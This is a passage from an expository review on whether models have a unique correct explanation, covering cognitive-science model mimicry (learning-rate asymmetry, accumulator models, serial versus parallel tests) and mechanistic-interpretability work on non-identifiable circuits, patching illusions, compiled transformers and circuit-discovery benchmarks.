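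The two learners still differ in how outcomes combine. For the first learner, winning rather than losing the first play adds 0.24 to the machine's value if the second play was a loss but only 0.18 if it was a win, because the larger learning rate for wins overwrites more of the past. For the second learner, it adds 0.21 either way. Katahira proposed a statistical test for this interaction that does not require fitting either model.

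Another solution is to fit a hybrid model that includes both unequal learning rates and a tendency to repeat choices. *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* (Sugawara and Katahira, 2021) showed in simulations that fitting such a hybrid can identify which mechanism generated the data. In the paper's own online experiment, repetition explained people's choices better than unequal learning rates did. The paper also applied the hybrid to two published data sets that had seemed to show unequal learning rates, and found them in only one.

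Palminteri (2023) then reanalysed nine experiments with 363 participants in *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning*. Adding a repetition term significantly reduced the estimated bias, but the bias remained when he combined the experiments and was significant in most of them separately. The best current reading is that people have both the bias and a tendency to repeat choices, and that models without a repetition term overestimate the bias.

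### When the variability is free

A model can also be flexible enough to fit any data. In *Unfalsifiability and mutual translatability of major modeling schemes for choice reaction time*, Jones and Dzhafarov (2014) proved this for the linear ballistic accumulator and the diffusion model, two leading accounts of how people make quick decisions. Both models let the speed at which evidence accumulates vary from trial to trial, usually with a normal distribution. The proof applies when this variation can have any distribution.

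In the linear ballistic accumulator, an option whose evidence rises at rate v reaches the threshold b after b/v seconds. With b = 1, a left rate of 2 and a right rate of 0 produce a left choice after 0.5 seconds, and a right rate of 1.25 and a left rate of 0 produce a right choice after 0.8 seconds. The proof converts any table of choices and response times into a table of rates in this way, and the model fits the table perfectly if the rates may have any distribution. In the diffusion model, noisy evidence drifts towards one of two boundaries, and the same construction works if the noise within each trial is set to zero.

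Jones and Dzhafarov concluded that the models' predictions come from assumptions that most people regard as technical details, such as the normal distribution, and not from the idea of accumulating evidence.

Heathcote, Wagenmakers and Brown (2014) replied in *The falsifiability of actual decision-making models* that nobody had proposed the unrestricted versions. The distributions are part of the models and make them falsifiable. With normally distributed rates, for example, the accumulator cannot produce many responses at 0.5 seconds, many at 0.8 and none in between. Smith, Ratcliff and McKoon (2014) objected in *The diffusion model is not a deterministic growth model* that a diffusion model without noise within trials is no longer a diffusion model. Jones and Dzhafarov answered that researchers still need to know which assumption explains a model's success.

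The replies are right that the models in use can fail, so their good fits are some evidence for them. But a good fit supports the accumulation process and the assumed distribution of rates only in combination, and few psychologists have a theoretical reason to prefer a normal distribution to some other bell-shaped one. A researcher who wants to attribute the fit to the accumulation of evidence should check that the conclusion holds under a different distribution.

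Comparing conditions can restore some of the missing constraint. If asking people to be careful doubles the threshold but does not change the rates, every decision in the simplified accumulator above should take exactly twice as long, whatever the distribution of rates. Real data could easily contradict that prediction. Jones and Dzhafarov acknowledged that assuming unchanged rates restricts the models, but doubted that instructions leave the rates unchanged.

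### Experiments that break the tie

Some changes to an experiment can distinguish a serial model from only some of the parallel models that mimic it. In one design that Townsend recommends, every item in the display is a target, so the person can respond as soon as any one of them is finished. A serial search should take equally long however many targets there are. In most parallel models, responses get faster with more targets, because the first of several items to finish tends to finish sooner than any single item would. But the parallel process with a fixed total speed also predicts no change, because its first completion always takes 40 milliseconds on average.

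Townsend and Nozawa (1995), in *Spatio-temporal properties of elementary perception*, developed a stronger test. The experimenter makes each of two items either easy or hard to process, for example by making it bright or dim, and measures response times T for all four combinations. The interaction contrast is

T(dim, dim) − T(dim, bright) − T(bright, dim) + T(bright, bright)

This asks whether dimming one item costs more time, less time or the same when the other is already dim. Suppose that a dim item takes 200 milliseconds on average and a bright one 100, again with exponential times. The predictions in milliseconds are:

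| Process | Both dim | One dim | Both bright | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial, must finish both | 400 | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| Serial, stops after the first | 200 | 150 | 100 | 0 |
| Parallel, must finish both | 300 | 233 | 150 | −17 |
| Parallel, stops after the first | 100 | 67 | 50 | +17 |

In a serial process the delays add up, so the contrast is zero. When a parallel process must finish both items, delaying one adds little to the response time if the other is late anyway, so the contrast is negative. When it can stop after the first item, one bright item is enough for a quick response, so only dimming both causes a long delay and the contrast is positive. These signs do not depend on the exponential distribution.

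The full distributions distinguish the two serial processes, which have the same contrast in their averages. Townsend and Nozawa calculate this contrast at each time t from the proportion of responses not yet made. For a serial process that stops after the first item, the contrast is always zero. For one that must finish both items, it is negative at short times and positive at longer ones, and these parts cancel in the average. For parallel processes, it keeps one sign throughout.

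This design links the four conditions, so it can distinguish models that previously mimicked each other exactly. In the serial imitation of the parallel model described earlier, the rate of the first stage is the sum of both items' rates. Brightening B would therefore speed up the first stage even on trials when the person is working on A. The test rules this out by assuming selective influence, which means that each manipulation affects only the processing of its own item. Without that assumption, a serial model could still reproduce the parallel results in all four conditions.

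Researchers can check part of this assumption, and it sometimes fails. Lentz and colleagues asked four listeners to detect a tone played to both ears in noise, with the tone either loud or faint in each ear. When both ears received the same sound, average response times were 307 milliseconds with two faint tones, 262 and 263 with one faint and one loud, and 257 with two loud ones. The contrast was +39 milliseconds, as if the ears worked in parallel and the listener responded to whichever finished first. But selective influence requires a faint tone in either ear to slow the processing of that tone, and making only one tone faint had no reliable effect on response times. They concluded that selective influence had failed, so they did not use the test to decide how the ears work together.

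Where the assumption seems to hold, the answers vary more than the old debate suggested. Townsend and Fifić used such methods to revisit memory search and found strong evidence of purely serial processing in some cases and purely parallel processing in others, with striking differences between individuals. *Serial processing of proximity groups and similarity groups* (Johansson and Ulrich, 2024) studied how people use the spacing or brightness of squares in a grid to see them as rows or columns. The results suggested a serial process that checks one cue and stops if that is enough, although some participants showed an unusual pattern.

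Measurements inside the brain are a more direct way to distinguish serial from parallel models. In *Distinguishing between parallel and serial processing in visual attention from neurobiological data*, Li, Kadohisa and colleagues (2020) analysed the activity of individual neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys looking at two objects. They assumed that each neuron responds to only one object at a time and estimated which one from its pattern of firing. In a serial process, all the neurons should respond to the same object at any moment, while in a parallel process they should be divided between the two. The neurons tended to be divided soon after the objects appeared and to converge on one object later in the trial. Most tests based on response times could not have found this change, because they assume that processing is either serial or parallel throughout.

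## Whether a network's behaviour has one correct explanation

Recordings from individual neurons helped researchers distinguish serial from parallel models when response times alone could not. Interpretability researchers can record or change any activation in a network, but many different explanations can still meet the field's own standards for validity. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found this in almost every network they tested in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They borrowed the idea of identifiability from statistics, which here means that exactly one explanation meets those standards, and used networks small enough to test the candidate explanations exhaustively.

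### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. An explanation had to state which logic gates (AND, OR and so on) the network uses and which neurons implement them. Researchers look for such explanations in two ways, and Méloux and colleagues tried both.

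One way to explain a network's behaviour is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They cut out every possible circuit, ran each as its own network and kept those that always gave the right answer. They then assigned a logic gate to each neuron in these circuits by choosing a threshold that divided the neuron's activations into 0s and 1s, and requiring these to match the gate's output given the neurons feeding into it.

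The other way is to start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. For example, one algorithm for XOR computes "at least one input is 1" and "not both inputs are 1", then combines them with AND. To test whether certain neurons compute one of these steps, researchers use an interchange intervention, which copies a value from one run into another. On the inputs (1, 1), "not both" is false, so the algorithm outputs 0. On (0, 1), "not both" is true, and copying that value into the run on (1, 1) makes the algorithm output 1. If the proposed neurons compute "not both", copying their activations between the same two runs should make the network output 1 too. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such pairs of runs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the copy.

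Both searches found far too much:

| Search | Explanations with a perfect score |
|---|---|
| Circuit first | 85 circuits, with an average of 535.8 assignments of gates each (45,543 in total) |
| Algorithm first | 159 placements in the network for only two algorithms, with at least one for each |

A second XOR network shows how one circuit can have so many interpretations. The activation of one of its neurons is below 0.151 when the inputs differ, between 0.151 and 0.397 when both are 0, and above 0.397 when both are 1. If activations above 0.151 count as 1, the neuron detects that the inputs are equal, which already solves the task, and the output neuron only has to reverse the result. If only activations above 0.397 count as 1, the neuron detects that both inputs are 1, and another neuron must be solving the task. This circuit has 24 interpretations, all consistent with the activations.

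The totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. The search did not require circuits to be minimal, so two of the 85 may differ only by one unnecessary connection. The neuron just described also has three levels, and its interpretations conflict only because each gate must be 0 or 1. But as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. These medians exclude networks for which a search found nothing. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one placement of an algorithm.

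Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. A larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Simplicity did not settle which explanation was correct either, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that anyone should dismiss a completely different explanation because it needs one extra neuron.

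### When both explanations are true

Some of these explanations may be compatible with each other. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit of A alone reproduces the output perfectly when B is set to 0, and a circuit of B alone does the same when A is set to 0. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them, because they are the same size and play identical roles.

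Interventions on single units do help. Suppose that X is 0 and the researcher forces one unit to 1, which makes the network output 1:

| Proposed circuit | Normal inputs | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| B alone | Correct | Wrong | Correct |
| A and B | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The network contains both A and B, and either is sufficient, so it would be a mistake to ask which is the true mechanism. The paper calls this overdetermination. A researcher who reports that "either A or B" explains the network has missed that it contains both. The inverse temperature and reward sensitivity described earlier are a different case. If the learning model is right, a person has one true value of each, but researchers can infer only their product from the person's choices, so a report of the product alone includes everything the choices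 can show.

The paper contrasts overdetermination with underspecification, where many explanations fit the data equally well and the data do not show which would hold up elsewhere. Underspecification mostly affects methods that only predict, such as probes and sparse autoencoders, and the remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation, for instance by limiting a probe's complexity. More interventions, and better targeted ones, are the remedy for overdetermination, which mostly affects methods that intervene, such as ablation and circuit searches. If at least one candidate explanation fits perfectly, a further intervention can reduce the number that do but cannot increase it. In a large network, however, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will separate the pathways.

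### Alternative groups of neurons in language models

Pretrained language models are too large to search exhaustively, but a small group of their neurons is not. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) searches such a group, following a demonstration by the company Goodfire. Goodfire removed 18 neurons from a model, which then answered "Simba" to a riddle whose answer is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. Yavuz wanted to know how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary, and whether other neurons would work equally well.

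He used three smaller models, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, and two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). He measured the margin, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the intermediate answer (here, Simba). Replacing all 12 neurons made the intermediate answer score higher than the right one in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing 12 random neurons never did.

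Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to change the preferred answer in Qwen, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

Such alternatives were more common when the model's original margin was small. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger one. A margin of 4 means that the model assigns the right answer about 55 times the probability of the intermediate one. Arithmetic probably explains much of this difference. If the neurons' effects all pushed the same way and added up exactly, two separate subsets could each overturn the margin only if the whole group's effect was more than twice the margin. The measured effects were close to additive. Whether a group of neurons looks unique therefore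 depends partly on how close the model already was to giving another answer.

The comparison is exploratory, because Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results. He also identified the separate subsets from the margin, without checking what text the model would write. He searched only among 12 preselected neurons, so cases where he found no alternatives may still have some elsewhere in the network.

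Earlier in the study, the measured effect of ablating neurons depended heavily on the type of ablation. Qwen3-0.6B had to pick a country's capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the margin between the options by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz replaced the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, the margin hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of only 0.12. Zeroing the neurons does damage because the model relies on this nearly constant signal, but there is no sign that the signal carries information about any particular capital. The two kinds of ablation agreed much better on the two-step questions. In Qwen3-1.7B, Yavuz selected neurons for their effect when set to zero, and giving them values from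 a different question did about as much damage.

### Comparing circuits from two networks

Researchers also compare circuits to find out whether two networks solve a task in the same way. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained networks to predict the next step of short logical proofs. One was an ordinary network, and another had three-quarters of its weights held at zero. In each network they listed the ten most important attention heads, the components that move information between words, and measured how much the lists overlapped:

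overlap = heads on both lists / heads on either list

The average overlap was 0.666 for examples that both networks got right, about the same as for two lists of ten that share eight heads. Most of this overlap came from the way the procedure broke ties. Many heads had equal scores, and the procedure took tied heads in numerical order, which favours the same heads in both networks. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, although the circuits and scores had not changed. The higher figure is therefore not good evidence that the networks use largely the same mechanism.

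Groups of connections overlapped by 0.163, compared with 0.155 for groups drawn at random in proportion to their scores. Even a high overlap can mean little without such a baseline. Two extractions of a circuit from one network overlapped by about 0.8, but in the sparse network, random selections of the same size overlapped by more than 0.75.

The two networks had different weights, so a low overlap may only mean that they work differently. The study is better evidence that an unreported detail can reverse a conclusion than that either network has several explanations. The researchers' ranking of three training methods by circuit size was more stable. It stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or represented the attention heads differently, but for one kind of circuit it changed when they set a stricter limit on the circuit's prediction error. The ranking also compares only size,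 and two circuits of the same size can consist of different components.

### Two algorithms for the same sums

Networks that give identical answers can also use different algorithms. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) studies networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 4 + 11 = 3. Both algorithms named in the title represent each number as a point on a circle.

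The clock algorithm adds the two angles. On a 12-hour face, 4 is at 120 degrees and 11 is at 330. Their sum is 450, which is the same as 90, the position of 3. A network can do this by multiplying coordinates:

cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b

The pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two points:

midpoint = cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2) · (cos((θₐ + θ_b)/2), sin((θₐ + θ_b)/2))

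All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, like a cut across a pizza. For a sum of 3, the line is at 45 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 90 degrees. The midpoint of 1 and 2 is on this line near the rim, and that of 4 and 11 is on it near the centre. If the two numbers are directly opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre, which can't be used to find the sum. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles with the numbers arranged differently on each.

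If θ_c is the angle of a possible answer c, the score that one circle contributes to it is proportional to

Clock: cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c)

Pizza: |cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2)| · cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c)

Both algorithms give the right answer the highest score, but only the pizza algorithm's scores depend on how far apart the two numbers are. The scores can therefore distinguish the algorithms when the answers alone can't. As with the serial and parallel models, a further measurement separates two mechanisms that mimic each other. Small differences in architecture or random starting weights can determine which algorithm a network learns, and some networks run both in parallel. A correct explanation of one network may therefore be wrong for another trained on the same sums.

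### A patch that creates the mechanism it finds

Interventions can also make a network respond through a pathway it does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) studied subspace patching, which replaces only an activation's component along one direction with the corresponding component from another input. Researchers use it because networks often seem to represent a feature as a direction across many neurons.

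Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that returns its input x:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃

The third unit carries x to the output. The first also contains x but is not connected to the output, and the second is connected but is 0 for every input. If x is 3 and we patch in the value from an input of 7 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two units, the hidden units change from (3, 0, 3) to (5, 2, 3), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 3 = 7. This matches the output for an input of 7, although the patch does not change the third unit. The first unit differs by 4 between the two inputs, and the patch adds half of that difference to the second unit, which affects the output. Patching both units completely would change the hidden units to (7, 0, 3) and leave the output at 3.

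Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence about Mary and John going shopping breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model predicts "Mary", relying partly on which name came first. To find a direction that carries the order of the names, they used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction step by step until patching along it has the desired effect. They searched first in a layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and then in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100 percent means that on average the model preferred the wrong name.

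| Patch | Layer with little role | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Along the direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Without the direction's disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

In the layer with little role, most of the effect depended on activations that cannot influence the output, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. All three patches worked in the residual stream, where "disconnected" means disconnected from the attention heads that matter most for this task. These effects appeared on sentences with new names and wording, so overfitting doesn't explain the illusion. There was even a direction with a stronger effect after the layer's weights were replaced with random ones.

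The distinction between an illusory direction and a real one is less clear in the three-unit network. Makelov and colleagues point out that if we describe its hidden layer with different axes, the "illusory" direction becomes the one that carries the signal. In GPT-2, such a change of axes would have to mix separate components, so they consider the distinction more meaningful there.

### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

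A direction is a restricted kind of explanation because it assumes that the network encodes a feature linearly. Networks may encode some features in more complicated ways, which is a reason to drop this assumption. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines the consequences of doing so. Its alignment maps translate a layer's activations into new variables, some of which represent steps of a proposed algorithm. To intervene on a step, the researcher translates the activations, replaces that variable's value with its value from another run, and translates the result back into activations.

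They proved that, if the map can be any reversible function, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for the task, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. Some activation in every layer can produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons, in the right order, to accommodate the algorithm's steps.
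5. The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Since each input leaves a unique trace in the activations, a sufficiently flexible map can in effect look up the input and calculate any step of the algorithm from it. After the swap, the map can translate back to whatever activation makes the rest of the network give the required answer. The map itself then carries out the algorithm, so the network need not use it.

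Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Pythia language models with random weights cannot do the task, but flexible maps still reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent on them. The theorem does not cover these models, because they violate its fifth assumption. With linear maps, accuracy rose roughly as the model got better at the task during training, and was nearly perfect only at the end.

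This problem resembles the dispute over decision models that can fit any data if the evidence may vary from trial to trial in any way. In that dispute, the data tested the restriction on variability along with the rest of the model, and the assumption that the map is linear is tested in the same way here. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps if there is reason to believe that the features are linear. Otherwise they know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. Testing a map on new cases offers some protection against overfitting. The map's accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that were not in its training data, which suggests that it had partly memorised the names.

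### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems that researchers often lump together as fragility:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on chance or on arbitrary settings | A new random seed gives a different circuit | Repeat the analysis, report uncertainty and correct for multiple tests |
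| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly | A linear probe for something encoded non-linearly | Report the remaining error and reconsider which explanations to permit |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | The gate assignments of the XOR network | Permit fewer explanations or add interventions, and report all that remain |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researcher measures one thing and claims another | A probe can detect a concept, so the network is said to compute it | Compare with networks that lack the mechanism, such as random ones |

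The patching illusion is an example of a mismatch between measurement and claim. Patching measures whether a direction can change the output, but researchers often use it to claim that the network normally uses that direction.

### One true algorithm or any useful one

Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether a network's behaviour has one correct explanation. Realists hold that a network carries out a particular algorithm and that interpretability should find it. Pragmatists hold that an explanation is a simplified model, which is good if it helps people predict and control the network, and that several explanations may do this equally well.

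The patching illusion has already led to an argument of this kind. As Méloux and colleagues recount, Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the directions found by distributed alignment search can still be used to predict and control what the model does, whether or not the model normally uses them. Méloux and colleagues think the disagreement goes away once each side states its goal. They also note that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but give the same predictions.

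The comparison with physics overstates how closely most of the explanations described here agree. The two formulations make the same predictions for every experiment, while rival explanations of a network usually do so only for the tests someone has run. In the network with two copies of its input, circuits A and B both predict the output perfectly. But if an engineer believed that A was the whole mechanism and removed it to stop the behaviour, the behaviour would continue. A pragmatist therefore has to say which interventions an explanation should predict the effects of, and test those predictions.

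*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatic side but argues that realists need much the same evidence. They can't claim to have found the true algorithm unless the evidence singles it out, so identifiability matters even more to them. The paper proposes that researchers first state which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. These choices make it a matter of fact which explanation is best. If several tie for best, researchers should report them all. The pragmatic position is more defensible because it allows for several goals without treating all explanations as equally good.

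### Do researchers state their assumptions?

Any claim to have found a mechanism depends on assumptions that rule out the alternatives. For example, a researcher who patches a component assumes that the patch does not activate a dormant pathway. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that papers should state such assumptions explicitly, as economists do when they claim that one thing causes another. None of the ten interpretability papers they examined had a section on these assumptions. Six discussed them partially and four not at all. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating the score from the assumptions, and three others did so in part. The two papers that clearly separated scores from assumptions were both critiques of existing methods, and one was the study of the patching illusion.

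One person coded these ten papers, which the researchers had picked deliberately, so the counts do not show how common the problem is. Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. But the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, which would not normally reveal whether the main text has such a section. They also agreed poorly about whether papers disclosed their assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The ten papers are therefore the better evidence, despite being so few.

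Lin and Liu answer three objections. The first is that interpretability is a kind of engineering, and they reply that papers making no causal claims would be exempt. The second is that formal requirements are premature in such a young field. They reply that the proposal does not impose any particular theory of causation, and that researchers would only have to state the assumptions their interventions already rely on. The third is that authors would paste in a standard paragraph. Lin and Liu accept that this could happen, and want reviewers to check whether authors have named a result that would count against each assumption.

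## Testing circuit discovery on networks with known mechanisms

Researchers test circuit discovery methods on networks with planted circuits to measure how often the methods get the right answer, which stating every assumption behind a circuit does not show. They make these networks either by calculating the weights from a program or by training.

### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network that language models use. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some operations change the value at each position of a sequence separately, as MLP layers do. Others select certain positions and average their values, as attention heads do.

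One example calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". It needs two variables:

is_x = 1 if the letter is "x", otherwise 0

frac_prevs = the average of is_x over this position and all earlier ones

For the input x, a, c, x, the first variable is 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles such a program in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph with one node for each operation.
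2. Work out which values each operation can produce.
3. Translate each operation into an MLP block or an attention head, using hand-designed weights.
4. Assign the blocks to layers so that each comes after the blocks it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, so that no two variables overlap.
6. Fill in the weight matrices.

In the compiled network, an MLP layer calculates is_x and an attention head in the next layer averages it. A discovery method should therefore return that MLP layer and that head. The residual stream has 14 dimensions: 12 hold the input and two hold the program's variables.

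Unlike compiled networks, trained networks usually have few weights that are exactly zero, and they often store several variables in overlapping directions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their compiled networks more realistic by training a matrix to compress the residual stream. The network that counts "x" still worked with six dimensions instead of 14. A compressed network for sorting numbers was almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original (1 would mean the same direction). The original had a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, while the compressed network seemed to encode the position as a single quantity. The program therefore no longer described the network exactly. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar".

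Compiled networks also show how far recovering behaviour can differ from recovering structure. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to take a compiled network's weights and write out the program it was compiled from. The model reproduced the program exactly in just over 30 percent of tests, but more than 70 percent of its programs behaved like the original. Some of the inexact programs may differ only trivially from the originals, so the gap between these figures is an upper limit on how often the model found a different mechanism with the right behaviour.

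### Training a network to follow a program

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, used training instead. Their collection has 86 small transformers, 85 of which follow compiled programs. The other follows a simplified version of a circuit that earlier researchers had proposed for sentences like the one about Mary and John. For each network, Gupta and colleagues decided in advance which attention heads and MLP layers should carry out each step. They then trained it to minimise three kinds of error:

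w₁ · Loss(H(b; V ← s), N(b; V ← s)) + w₂ · Loss(y(b), N(b; U ← s)) + w₃ · Loss(y(b), N(b))

Here H is the compiled network, N is the network in training, b and s are two inputs, and y(b) is the right answer for b. The arrow means that a value from the run on s replaces the value in the run on b.

The term with w₁ penalizes any difference between the effect on the output of replacing a program step V in the compiled network and that of replacing the corresponding components in the new one. The term with w₂, the strictness loss, penalizes any change in the answer when a component U outside the planned circuit is replaced. The term with w₃ penalizes wrong answers when nothing is replaced.

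A small example shows why the strictness loss is necessary. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2, and only component A belongs to the planned circuit. A holds 3x, B and C each hold x, and the output is A + B − C + 2. The network always gives the right answer, and replacing A has the right effect, because B and C cancel. But if x is 1 and B's value comes from a run in which x was 4, the output is 8 instead of 5. Gupta and colleagues confirmed that when they trained networks without the strictness loss, components outside the planned circuit often affected the output.

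In the 17 networks they evaluated, only one outside component was replaced at a time, so outside components could still back one another up. In the 69 networks they added later, each outside component had a 50 percent chance of being replaced at every step, which discourages such backup.

The objective does not push the weights to resemble those of ordinary training. Gupta and colleagues checked the resemblance afterwards for the task of counting "x", by comparing histograms of the weights with those of a normally trained network. The Kullback-Leibler divergence was 0.16 for their network and 6.87 for the compiled one. Their network was much closer by this measure, but networks with similar histograms can still organise their computations differently.

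Gupta and colleagues also tested the planted circuits with types of ablation they had not used in training. Replacing a single component outside the circuit with its average rarely changed the network's answer, but replacing one with zero sometimes did, and in one network it changed every answer. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with averages, accuracy ranged from 63 to 100 percent on the 14 classification tasks. On the task of counting "x", accuracy was 0 percent, but accepting errors of up to 0.25 raised it to 84 percent. A planted circuit can therefore get a poor faithfulness score even though it is the correct circuit. Gupta and colleagues accept that their circuits may not be "entirely true", but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

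### How the main methods choose connections

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) works backwards from the network's output. It replaces the signal on one connection at a time with the signal that connection carries on another input, and permanently removes the connection if the output changes by less than a set threshold. This is slow in a large network because ACDC tests every connection separately.

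Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all the connections at once. If a connection carries the signal a on the original input and a′ on the other input, and m is the output measure, then

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

EAP assumes that m changes at a constant rate between a and a′. If m equals the signal up to a limit of 1, and the signal falls from 3 to 0, the true effect is −1. But the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slope at several points between the two inputs. In this example the average slope is 1/3, which gives the correct effect of −1.

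Edge pruning gives every connection a mask value between 0 and 1. It trains these values to preserve the network's output while penalising the number of connections kept. Subnetwork probing also trains a mask. One version masks whole components and another masks connections.

### Which methods find the planted circuits

Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on their 16 main networks. They scored each by its AUROC, which is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen connection from the planted circuit above a randomly chosen one from outside it. Random rankings score 0.5 on average and perfect ones score 1. ACDC came out slightly ahead:

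| Compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 91% | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 74% | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 56% | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 54% | 0.03 |

Earlier comparisons relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, and had not shown a clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. Here, the version of subnetwork probing that masks components is clearly worse than ACDC. The evidence that the version that masks connections is also worse is weak, since a p-value of 0.03 is unremarkable among so many comparisons. The tests found no clear difference between ACDC and EAP-IG, but with only 16 networks they could have missed a moderate one.

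EAP may also have done badly because of how Gupta and colleagues trained the networks. They continued until every replacement had exactly the right effect, and then found that the gradients, on which EAP depends entirely, were very small. Its poor result may therefore not carry over to ordinary networks.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MIB*, adds larger networks and standard scores. It covers four tasks, from the Mary-and-John sentences to school science questions, and four pretrained language models with up to eight billion parameters. Its measure of faithfulness is

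f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m measures how strongly the output favours the right answer, C is the circuit, N is the whole network and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A circuit that does as well as the whole network scores 1.

Since a larger circuit usually scores higher, Mueller and colleagues test each method at ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the connections to all of them. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a fraction k of the connections, the two summary scores are

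CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR rewards a method for finding the components that help the network answer correctly. CMD measures how far the circuits' behaviour is from the network's, so it also penalises a circuit that does better than the network. EAP-IG generally had the best scores.

Nobody knows the true circuits of these language models, so the benchmark also includes one network with a planted circuit for the Mary-and-John task. For this task, the table compares CMD on GPT-2 with AUROC on the planted circuit.

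| Method | CMD on GPT-2 (0 is best) | AUROC on the planted circuit (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| EAP, replacing signals with averages | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| EAP-IG, averaging between activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| A learned mask | 0.03 | 0.74 |

Exact patching measures the effects that EAP only estimates. It had the best faithfulness on GPT-2 but did worse than random scores at finding the planted circuit. Using averages made EAP far less faithful on GPT-2 but no worse at recovery. These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the faithfulness and recovery results come from different networks, and the recovery results come from only one. Random scores averaged 0.44 on that network instead of 0.5, so small differences mean little. Mueller and colleagues also gave exact patching fewer examples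 because it is slow. Its more basic weakness is that it tests each connection separately. If two connections carry the same signal, removing either one alone may change nothing.

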